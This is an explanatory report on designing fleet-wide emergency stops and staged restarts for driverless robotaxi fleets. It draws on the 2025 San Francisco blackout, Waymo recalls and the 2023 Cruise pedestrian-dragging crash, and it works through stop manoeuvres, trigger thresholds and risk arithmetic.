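# Stopping a whole fleet of autonomous vehicles, and returning it to service in stages

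## What a fleet-wide stop is for

A fleet-wide stop is an order or rule that halts every driverless vehicle in a defined group, up to the whole fleet, because of a danger they share. Most of these vehicles are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In normal service, a driving system, the main automated software and hardware, controls each car. Developers build this system largely on machine learning. It works within an operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours that its makers designed it for or a regulator permits. When the car cannot or should not continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over, which should end in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition.

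Every car can already stop itself this way, so a second means of stopping them all together needs a justification.

### Why a vehicle's own stop is not enough

A car can stop itself only when it detects a problem. Self-checks can detect faults such as a dead laser sensor or a crashed computer. Waymo's *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car* (2016) describes thousands of these checks running every second on the company's cars. A car can keep driving with low tyre pressure, but it stops or pulls over if a laser sensor fails.

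On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, but nobody was hurt. Waymo later recalled about 3,800 vehicles because they too could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). A month later it recalled nearly 3,900 because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A car that does not recognise a closure sign will not stop for it. Few cars had made either error of judgement, but the recalls covered thousands because the cars share software.

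Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes several supposedly independent parts fail at once. Cars running the same software release tend to make the same mistakes, unlike human drivers, whose mistakes vary. Shared maps carry the same risk, since one wrong lane in an update reaches every car that downloads it. Shared servers do too, as shown by an outage that stranded robotaxis in Wuhan, China.

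The common cause can also lie in the vehicles' surroundings. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a committee hearing, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

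Self-checks also run on shared code. In October 2021, a Pony AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, traced the crash to a chain of small rounding errors. A diagnostic function could flag a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. The recall covered only three vehicles, but the same line of code in a fleet of thousands could have shut down many cars in one afternoon.

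### The fleets of late 2026, and an invented one

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The October figure may already be low, because a recall in late November covered 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

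The Chinese developers are not far behind. Pony AI's third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) gives more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. These are part of a fleet of about 4,100 "Level 4" vehicles, which need no human driver within set limits. For Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, the available measure is distance. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and a presence in 30 cities by October.

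Registration counts can overstate the number of vehicles in service, as Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) warns. It reports that the Texas state register listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymos on 11 November. Bloomberg estimates from about ten weeks earlier, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), put Waymo at about 450 cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston combined, plus a few dozen in San Antonio. Growth over those weeks could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

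To illustrate the arithmetic of a stop, suppose that an operator runs 1,000 vehicles in one city, all on the same software, and that each drives 12 hours and 180 miles a day. Together they cover 180,000 miles a day. The assumed fleet size is realistic, since Herger relays estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The assumed mileage is on the high side. Waymo adds around 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or roughly 140 miles per car per day across a fleet of about 4,000.

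If the fleet's software had a defect that appeared once in a million miles, one car would drive for about 15 years before encountering it, while the fleet would encounter it every five or six days. Only someone monitoring the whole fleet could recognize the defect, and that person needs a way to act on every vehicle.

How quickly the stop order is given also matters. The assumed cars average 15 miles an hour, so with all 1,000 on the road, the fleet drives another 250 miles for every minute the order is late.

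Stopping a fleet also interrupts trips and cancels rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in California in September, with nearly half of the miles driven empty. If the invented fleet had the same pattern, a stop with every car out would catch more than 500 cars with passengers inside. Using the city estimates above, the California figure comes to up to 24 rides per car per day, and WeRide reports 21 in China. At those rates, stopping the invented fleet for one day would cancel more than 20,000 rides.

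### From trigger to restart

A fleet-wide stop works as a chain: trigger, override, signal, stop, restart authorisation, release by layers.

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that causes a stop of a stated scope. The scope matters as much as the condition. For example, two similar collisions within a day might stop only the cars running one software version, or only those in one district. A false stop is one made when there was no danger. More sensitive triggers catch more real dangers but also cause more false stops, so whoever writes the triggers has to decide how many false stops to accept.

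The override is a separate, simple safety system with no learned component, and it can stop the vehicle whatever the driving system commands. It reads the driving system's sensors as well as its own and acts on listed conditions. Leaving out machine learning has a real cost, because the override will miss any danger that nobody thought to list. In exchange, engineers can read its rules and test them one by one, and a gap in the driving system's training data does not carry over to it. The shared sensors are a compromise. They give the override a fuller view of the road, and they also open a path by which one blinded camera could mislead both systems. (California's rules use "override system" in another sense, for equipment with which first responders can immobilise a car at the scene.)

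The stop signal reaches vehicles that have not detected a problem themselves. An operations centre can send an order to stop, or it can set vehicles to stop when they lose contact with it. One way to do this is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence tells the vehicle to stop. Another is a drive permission, a time-limited authorisation to keep driving that lapses unless the centre renews it. Both methods protect against a broken link, but they can also cause a false stop when there is an ordinary network fault.

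The next step is the stop itself, a minimal risk manoeuvre that many vehicles perform at about the same time. Remote assistance staff can help afterwards by advising a vehicle or confirming its plans, without driving it in real time. California's rules distinguish them from remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time. Both help one vehicle at a time, but a fleet-wide stop can produce a thousand requests in a minute.

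A stopped vehicle or group needs a restart authorisation, a recorded decision by a named person or body that it may drive again. Vehicles then return to service in release layers, groups that restart together under their own limits on speed, roads, area and hours. A stage gate is the evidence that a layer must produce before the operator releases another layer or relaxes the limits.

### Four kinds of halt

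News reports tend to use "stopped", "paused" and "suspended" for several different events.

| Kind of halt | Who decides | What the vehicles do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop of one vehicle | The vehicle itself, or remote staff | One vehicle brakes or pulls over | It resumes, or someone drives or tows it away |
| Fleet-wide stop | The operator, or a trigger written in advance | Every vehicle in the group halts with its trip unfinished | A restart authorisation |
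| Suspension of service | The operator | Vehicles finish their trips and drive to a depot | The operator reopens the service |
| Withdrawal of a permit | A regulator | Nothing at once; the operator has to take them off the road | The regulator restores the permit |

Many emergency stops at the same moment can look like a fleet-wide stop, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. But the California State Assembly attributes those stops to the dark traffic signals, which each car encountered separately. Nobody had chosen which cars should halt, and nobody could release them all with one decision. California's rules of April 2026, which came after the blackout, require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active travel lane from which the car cannot continue until a person retrieves or drives it. The report must state whether several cars of the same manufacturer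 were involved simultaneously.

After a fleet-wide stop, unlike a suspension of service, the cars do not drive themselves back to the depot. Waymo's cars finished their trips and returned to their depot after the blackout, which is reasonable if the driving system is sound. Suppose the system is suspect and each of the 1,000 cars in the invented fleet is five miles from home, so that the drive back adds 5,000 miles. If the defect appears once in a million miles, the chance that it appears on the way is about one in 200, and driving home is probably better than leaving the cars in the street. If it appears once in 10,000 miles, the chance is about two in five, which favors stopping the cars where they are. An intruder in the company's servers also favors stopping them there, because the danger can't be estimated from mileage.

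Withdrawing a permit is a legal act that does not physically stop any car. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit. So in August 2023, after cars from General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, the department settled for a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and the company never regained the right to run without a human driver. The new rules also let the DMV reduce the number of vehicles, shrink the operational design domain, shorten hours, or require a person on board. Such restrictions can leave most of a service running. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, rides on surface streets continued, as Sataua described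 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Unlike a fleet-wide stop, a recall is a formal filing about a defect and its remedy, and the cars may keep operating while engineers write the fix.

### How much of the design exists

None of the works named above describes a fleet-wide override independent of the driving system and free of learned components. These works are a small part of what the industry has written, and an operator may have built such an override without publishing it. Its separate parts do have precedents.

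Waymo came nearest on the vehicle side. By 2016 each of its cars carried a second computer solely to monitor the main one and, if needed, pull over or stop the car. It was designed to avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection. Each backup served only its own car. Waymo presented it as a safeguard for the rare case when the main computer goes offline. That failure is easier to detect than one where the main computer is running normally but misjudges a flooded road. The company did not say whether the backup used machine learning, and its present cars may work differently.

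Operations centres already have a channel to the whole fleet. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a study for the research organisation MITRE, draw on visits to several centres. Staff there help individual cars through remote assistance and steer the fleet with geofenced avoidance areas, which are map zones that cars must keep out of. Such an instruction can reach every car, but the driving system has to obey it, so a defect in that system could also prevent cars from following the instruction. Rudin and colleagues propose measures for judging a centre that include forced minimal risk manoeuvres, the time it takes to put an avoidance area in place, and fleet downtime.

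AB 1777, a California statute of 2024, also provides for a remote operator who can immobilise a car, and it lets emergency officials send a manufacturer a geofencing message to keep its cars out of an area. The state's precedents for returning cars to service are looser. A company under a DMV restriction may ask the department to lift it by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, which resembles a restart authorisation. New permits are also granted in steps, and a vehicle under 10,000 pounds must cover 50,000 test miles with a driver before the DMV will let it run without one. This is effectively a stage gate, but it was written for a company's first entry to the road, not its return after a stop.

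## Choosing how and where the vehicles stop

An order to stop a fleet has to specify how each car stops. The operator can choose among six measures, from harshest to mildest: cut drive power, brake in lane, pull over, leave the freeway, finish the trip and park, or refuse new trips. Harsh measures leave cars in bad places, but they need few working parts, so they suit cars whose driving system can't be trusted. Mild measures get cars out of the way but rely on the suspect system for minutes or miles.

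### From cutting power to refusing trips

Factory engineers already have terms for this choice in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, and the machine runs down uncontrolled. A category 1 stop uses power to stop the machine under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. A machine that still has power can start again, and the standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

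The standard is about industrial machines, so applying it to cars is an analogy.

| Measure | Nearest category | What must still work | Danger it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut drive power | 0 | The cut-off switch, and a brake that needs no electricity | Electrical failure, or a motor that no longer obeys commands |
| Brake in lane | 1 | Brakes, and enough steering to hold the lane | A driving system that misreads the road, or an intruder who can command it |
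| Pull over | 1 if drive power then goes off, otherwise 2 | Brakes, steering, drive power, and detection of people, cyclists and free curb | A fault that allows a few hundred more feet of driving |
| Leave the freeway | 2 | The whole driving system, and knowledge of which exits are open | A defect or hazard confined to freeways |
| Finish the trip and park | 2 | The whole driving system, and somewhere to park | A rare defect, or an overloaded operations centre |
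| Refuse new trips | None, since no car stops | The dispatch software | An unconfirmed report, or an approaching storm |

Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a car. On a flat road, a car that loses drive at 25 miles an hour can roll for several hundred yards, perhaps without power steering. A Category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, makes sense only if the car has a brake that works when the electronics aren't working.

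*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a brake that can stop a vehicle after its electronics fail. The brake keeps hydraulic pressure in reserve behind a valve. While the electronics work, they send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a planning unit resets the valve several times a second to the braking strength that best suits the current traffic. If the signal stops, the valve releases the pressure to the brakes at the last strength set, and a weak lock holds the steering at its current angle. The team tested a prototype on closed roads and in simulated traffic.

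The braking strength is adjustable because full braking isn't always safest. It usually is on a dry city street at low speed, but it can cause a rear-end collision on a highway or a skid on a wet road. A gentler stop can also let the car clear an intersection or a railway crossing. The design's one weakness for a fleet-wide stop is that its planning unit uses the driving system's predictions about nearby traffic, so the braking strength is suspect whenever those predictions are. A separate branch of the hydraulics applies full pressure regardless of the plan, which makes it better suited to an override.

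The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) is an industry recommendation for how a car should stop when a passenger asks it to. The car first looks for an immediately available place outside the traffic lanes. If there is none, it makes a controlled stop in its own lane. It may then switch on its hazard lights and stay put until someone, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to continue. It should also be able to stand still indefinitely without power, which matters on a hill.

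That order of preference assumes that the car can still perceive its surroundings correctly. If a possible perception fault is the reason for the stop, driving on to find a parking space is risky, and the car should brake in its lane. Once it has stopped, only the drive motor needs to lose power. The lights, doors, cameras and radio link should stay powered so that passengers can get out and remote staff can see what is around the car.

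Having the cars leave the freeway would suit a defect like the one behind Waymo's construction-zone recall, since they could keep operating on surface streets. But cars with that defect had driven past ramp-closure signs, so the operator would have to send them a list of open exits instead of relying on them to detect closed ones.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send remote assistance a request to confirm that it can cross, then wait for the answer. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that there was no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above usual, answers slowed,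 and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Over 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. According to the filing, the count includes ordinary waits in traffic, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have mistaken stops for cars, which averaged about two stops each.

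Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller outages. Even on that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but hundreds of cars queued in the street as they waited for the same few people to respond.

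The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. The dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, including the one of 53 minutes, took up two hours and 36 minutes between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., most of it on hold. Fire department records list three responses that Waymo cars hindered:

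- At about 2:20 p.m. the first crew at the burning substation that had caused the blackout found a Waymo car in the way, and had to move it before other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city had sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes later.

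Stopped Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one for 41 minutes. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, and it believes busy staff left many incidents unreported. The first of the three responses seems to conflict with Waymo's account of trouble-free early hours, though one car could have been in the way even if the fleet was mostly working.

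Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Refusing new trips did not clear the cars already on the street. Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought cars back to its depots in waves. It had begun recalling some as early as 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power, so a plan to return cars to depots has to allow for the depots losing power too.

Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of this particular queue, but they would not help much if 1,000 cars were ordered to stop and each needed a person's attention. The stop manoeuvre itself should therefore not depend on an answer from remote assistance.

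### When a car should hold still

Making every car clear the lane as soon as it can helps keep stopped cars from blocking ambulances, but it can also endanger people near the car. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023 was trying to clear the lane.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the next lane in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but about 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 miles an hour. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reports that California's DMV said the pull-over may have injured her further.

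The car had registered a collision but classified it as a side impact, and the software's response to many collisions was to pull over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which covers 950 units of the Cruise system, describes a subsystem that detected a collision and then either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, so the car could have stayed still instead of pulling over. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about Cruise cars blocking traffic had encouraged such a design. That is conjecture, but the pressure to avoid blocking traffic was real, and the blackout has renewed it for every operator.

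A crude check ended the drag. One wheel was spinning against the woman's body, and the mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Without the check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Its software never identified that a person was underneath, although her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had already begun to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman wants the car to stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, is unambiguous.

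In a fleet-wide stop, a car that has made any contact, or lost track of a person close by, should therefore brake, cut its drive power and hold still until a human has looked around and under it. The rule should apply however the car classifies the collision, because the Cruise car got that classification wrong. In the terms of IEC 60204-1, the rule requires a category 1 stop, whereas the Cruise car made a category 2 stop, which left the power on and the software free to move the car again.

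A fleet order to pull over must not release a car from this hold. The few cars in it should go to the front of the remote assistance queue. Staff need live views from every camera, since the first clip the Cruise car sent showed only the collision. If a car is holding still on a railway crossing or beside a fire, a person on the scene or working remotely has to weigh the danger of moving it against the danger of leaving it there.

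The rule will sometimes make a car block a lane because it bumped a traffic cone. This matters little if the car can reach a human in five seconds, but it is a serious problem if that takes 53 minutes, as it did in the blackout. However, the rule applies only to cars that have touched something or lost sight of someone, and in most fleet-wide stops there would be few of them.

Koopman reports that Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". The company grounded all its driverless cars later that month, days after the DMV suspended its permit.

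### Blocked ambulances and blocked streets

The three hindered responses in San Francisco all happened on one evening, but driverless vehicles have obstructed emergency services at other times too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports to compile a table of driverless vehicles that stopped badly or ignored human instructions, with eleven entries from 2022 to 2026. In three of them a vehicle got in the way of emergency services, though one of these was a food-delivery robot. The most serious recent case was in Austin, Texas, where a car stalled in the roadway near a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. The car obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand.

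In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, clustered in the lanes of narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather but still partly blocked traffic, in one place on a ramp. How well pulling over works therefore depends on the spot the car finds.

The survey can't show how often any of this happens, because it draws on news reports and hearings, which focus on stops that went wrong, and doesn't count the stops that went well. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters. That would help a working car, but a car that has stopped because its perception may be faulty should not rely on that perception to interpret gestures.

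Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) studied how many hacked cars would have to stop suddenly, all at once, to block a city (*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, *Physical Review E*). They first simulated traffic on a single road and found that the outcome depended mainly on the positions of the stopped cars. A road closes when stopped cars happen to stand side by side across all its lanes, too close together for another car to weave between them.

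For two lanes in the same direction the arithmetic is short. Take a road of length L with n stopped cars in each lane, at random positions. Two cars in neighbouring lanes block the way if their centres are less than s apart, where s is 14 metres, twice the length that a car takes up in dense traffic. The chance of that for any one pair is (s/L)(2 − s/L). There are n² such pairs, and the model treats them as independent, so the probability that at least one pair closes the road is

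P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^(n²)

With six stopped cars per lane on a kilometre of road, P is a little over 60%. The formula also fitted vehicle positions that the US Department of Transportation had recorded on real roads.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the general version to every street on a map of Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, or about 10% of the cars the streets could hold, the street network broke into pieces with no route between them. With fewer than roughly 2,500 stopped cars, over 95% of the streets stayed open, but in one run 2,500 cars closed more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

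These figures assume that every car stops in its lane at the same instant and that nobody moves it afterwards, and they ignore intersections. The model also treats every one-lane street as closed as soon as any car in the city stops, which is too pessimistic when few cars have stopped. It is too optimistic in leaving out the ordinary jam that builds up behind a single obstacle, and in spreading the cars evenly when robotaxis actually gather where the passengers are.

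The last point matters most for the invented fleet. Suppose its 1,000 cars stop across a city with 1,000 kilometres of lane, or one car per kilometre of lane. A given kilometre of two-lane road then has about a 3% chance of closing. If half of the cars are downtown, on 100 kilometres of lane, the density there is five cars per kilometre of lane and the chance rises to about 50%. The fleet could therefore shut a business district, though it is far too small to break up a road network the size of Manhattan's.

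The disruption from a stop also depends on which streets the vehicles block. Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, modelled how jams spread from blocked points in Boston. Almost 80% of the fastest rush-hour routes ran through the most important 5% of intersections. With a few of those closed, half of the city's road space filled with standing cars in two to four hours. Drivers in the model keep setting out at the rush-hour rate and nobody clears the blockage, so real jams would probably spread more slowly. An operator can still prepare by loading a list of critical intersections, ramps, fire-station exits and rail crossings into every car in advance. A car that gets a stop order inside one of those zones can then drive out of it before stopping.

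### When a stop does more harm than driving on

A suspected defect leaves the operator with two risks to compare: that of letting the fleet drive for another hour while engineers investigate, and that of 1,000 cars standing in the street. For the invented fleet, an hour with every car out is 15,000 miles. Let q be the probability that the defect is real, r the number of dangerous errors per mile if it is, and h the number of serious injuries per error. Let p be the average number of serious injuries that one stopped car causes. Then:

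- expected harm of driving for an hour = 15,000 × q × r × h
- expected harm of stopping = 1,000 × p

The two are equal when 15 × q × r × h = p, where 15 is the number of miles one car drives in an hour. The size of the fleet cancels out, but only if each stopped car does the same harm however many stop. Phone queues and closed streets increase the harm per car as more cars stop, which is a reason against stopping a large fleet all at once.

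The only figures at hand for estimating p come from the blackout, and they are rough. The fire department recorded three hindered responses across 1,593 stops, or about 1.9 per 1,000 stopped cars. But most of those stops ended when the car drove on, which a car under a stop order can't do. SFMTA estimates that as many as 64 stops ended in manual retrieval. If all three hindered responses came from those 64 stops, the rate would be about 47 per 1,000 stopped cars.

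We also assume, without data, that one in 100 hindered responses and one in ten dangerous driving errors lead to a serious injury that would not otherwise have happened. Stopping the fleet then causes 0.019 serious injuries on the low estimate and 0.47 on the high one. The table shows how likely the defect has to be before stopping is the safer choice.

| Errors if the defect is real | Expected serious injuries in an hour if it is real | Stop if the probability exceeds (low estimate) | Stop if the probability exceeds (high estimate) |
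|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 miles | 1.5 | about 1% | about 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 0.15 | about 13% | never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 miles | 0.0015 | never | never |

"Never" means that even if the defect certainly exists, it would do less harm in the hour than the stop would. That can change over a longer period. In a full day of 180,000 miles, a defect that appears once in a million miles would cause an expected 0.018 serious injuries, nearly as many as the low estimate for the stop.

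The error rate matters, but an operator can usually put limits on it. A defect that appears once in 1,000 miles would occur about 15 times an hour across the fleet, so the operator would soon confirm it unless an update had just introduced it. In the middle row, the decision depends on the assumption about stopped cars. On the low estimate, the operator should stop the fleet once it suspects a 13% chance of a defect. On the high estimate, it should not stop the fleet at all, although both estimates come from the same three incidents.

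The high estimate looks closer to the truth for cars that stop in their lanes and stay there. It may still be too high for an ordinary day, because the fire department received 58% more calls than usual around the blackout, so there were more emergency vehicles to block. Both estimates leave out rear-end collisions during braking and passengers who step out into traffic.

The operator can change p, however, by choosing where the cars stop. If each car drives up to a tenth of a mile further to find a space at the curb, the fleet covers up to another 100 miles. Over that distance, a defect that causes one error every 10,000 miles would be expected to cause up to 0.001 serious injuries. Even on the low estimate of the harm from stopping in lane, pulling over is worth this risk if it prevents about 5% of that harm. The case for sending every car five miles to a depot is less clear, because the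 expected harm is 0.05 serious injuries, which is worse than stopping in lane on the low estimate but much better on the high one.

This favors pulling over as the standard manoeuvre for a fleet-wide stop on city streets, with braking in lane for cars that find no space at once. The calculation doesn't apply when the danger doesn't build up with each mile driven, as with an intruder or a driving system that has stopped detecting cyclists. Such a driving system is most dangerous as it crosses the bike lane to reach the curb. In both cases the cars should brake where they are.

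## Listing the conditions that trigger a stop

An operator will lose time if it starts weighing these risks only after something has gone wrong. Triggers let it do most of that work beforehand. Rudin and colleagues recommend the same approach for operations centres in general, with staff following set processes for foreseeable incidents rather than depending on an experienced colleague to devise a response on the spot.

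### What a trigger has to specify

A trigger needs a measured quantity, a threshold, a time window, a scope, a type of stop, and the name or role of whoever may cancel the stop. If any of these is missing, staff will have to argue about it during the emergency.

California's April 2026 rules offer a good model for defining a measurable condition. According to the California State Assembly, a company testing autonomous vehicles must report a braking event when a car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a posted limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Two engineers reading the same log would agree on whether that happened. But the rule only covers reporting, so an operator would have to add how many such events trigger a stop, over what period, which cars then stop and how, and who can call off the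 stop.

The operator should check for stop conditions without relying on the driving system that may be at fault. A car that doesn't detect a ramp closure won't report entering the closed ramp, so the operator has to compare the cars' positions with the road agency's list of closures. Passengers can also report problems. One man told CBS News that his Waymo sped through a freeway construction zone in May 2026 with police chasing it.

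Sometimes the driving system detects a hazard and drives on anyway. In the San Antonio flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A rule based on the driving system's own warnings could have stopped the car by braking when the system reported possibly impassable water ahead and the car was still moving towards it.

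A rate also needs a sensible denominator. Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Seven wrong entries in a day come to less than 0.1% of that figure. But many of those zones must be on surface streets, where the defect was not the issue. The number of freeway closures the cars met would be a fairer denominator and would give a much higher rate.

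Finally, the data has to arrive in time. Rudin and colleagues note that companies often detect swerving and hard braking from logs that cars upload at the depot, because mobile networks can't carry everything a car records. For a trigger with a ten-minute window, each car has to recognise the event itself and send a short message.

### A sample list

The thresholds in this table are invented. A real operator would set them from its own logs.

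| Condition | Quantity and threshold | Window | First scope and stop | When the scope widens | Who may cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | Any contact, or a person lost from view within 2 metres | Immediate | The car brakes, cuts drive power and holds still | A second case on the same software version within 7 days, or logs that trace the first to shared software: that version parks | Remote staff for the car, after looking around and under it; the safety chief for the version |
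| Disagreement between override and driving system | The override calls for braking and the driving system does not brake for 0.3 seconds | Immediate | The car brakes in lane | Three cars on different streets within ten minutes: that version pulls over | Remote staff for the car; the safety chief for the version |
| Loss of braking or positioning | Brake pressure below the commanded level for 0.2 seconds, or position uncertain by over 1 metre for 1 second | Immediate | The car brakes in lane, on its backup brake if necessary | Three cars within an hour that share a part, map or version: every car that shares it | A technician for the car; the safety chief for the group |
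| Repeated entry into closed roads | Two cars past a closure | Rolling 24 hours | Cars leave that type of road in that city | One entry after a declared fix: that type of road everywhere | The safety chief |
| Evidence of intrusion | One car obeys a command that nobody at the centre sent | Immediate | Every car that the same servers can reach brakes in lane | Already at its widest | The security chief and the safety chief together |
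| Faulty update | Override stops per 10,000 vehicle-hours at five times the old version's rate, with at least four stops | First 48 hours | Cars on the new version pull over | The old version's rate rises too: the whole fleet | The safety chief |
| Human order | One order from a person on the authorised list | None | Whatever the order names; pull over if it names no manoeuvre | A further order | Whoever gave it, or a superior |

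A single event can halt the whole fleet only if it is an intrusion or a human order. Failed log-ins and rejected commands are too common to justify a fleet-wide stop, but a car that obeys a forged command shows that an intruder can already steer it.

Loss of positioning is a difficult condition to check because the check can be wrong, as it was in Pony AI's 2021 crash. A one-second window might filter out such a false reading. If it doesn't, the car still makes a controlled stop, whereas Pony's system switched off.

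To detect a faulty update, the operator has to compare the old and new versions over the same hours and districts, so that a downpour affects both alike. Rudin and colleagues advise treating each release as a break in the data, since a retrained model can behave in ways nobody has seen before. An operator that updates every car overnight cannot make this comparison, because no car still runs the old version.

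A human order can conflict with the other rows. When officials in California send a geofencing message, any car already inside the area must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car that pulled over there would break the order. The hold after contact with a person should still take priority, and the list has to state this in advance.

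In a report for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Checking the list of stop conditions against those headings is a quick way to find gaps. The table above covers health and behaviour fairly well but has no row for weather, which an operator in San Antonio would need.

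### From one car to the whole fleet

Suppose the override makes one false stop per 10,000 vehicle-hours. A single car driving 12 hours a day would make a false stop about once every two years and three months. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars drives 12,000 vehicle-hours a day, so it would make 1.2 false stops a day. If each one halted the whole fleet, the city would lose its service more than once a day, so one car's stop can't be allowed to halt all the others.

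The usual remedy is to require several stops close together. With every car out for the same 12 hours, false stops arrive at 0.1 an hour, or m = 0.0167 in ten minutes. If they are independent of one another, a rule that requires k stops within ten minutes gives approximately

false fleet stops per day = 1.2 × m^(k−1) / (k−1)!

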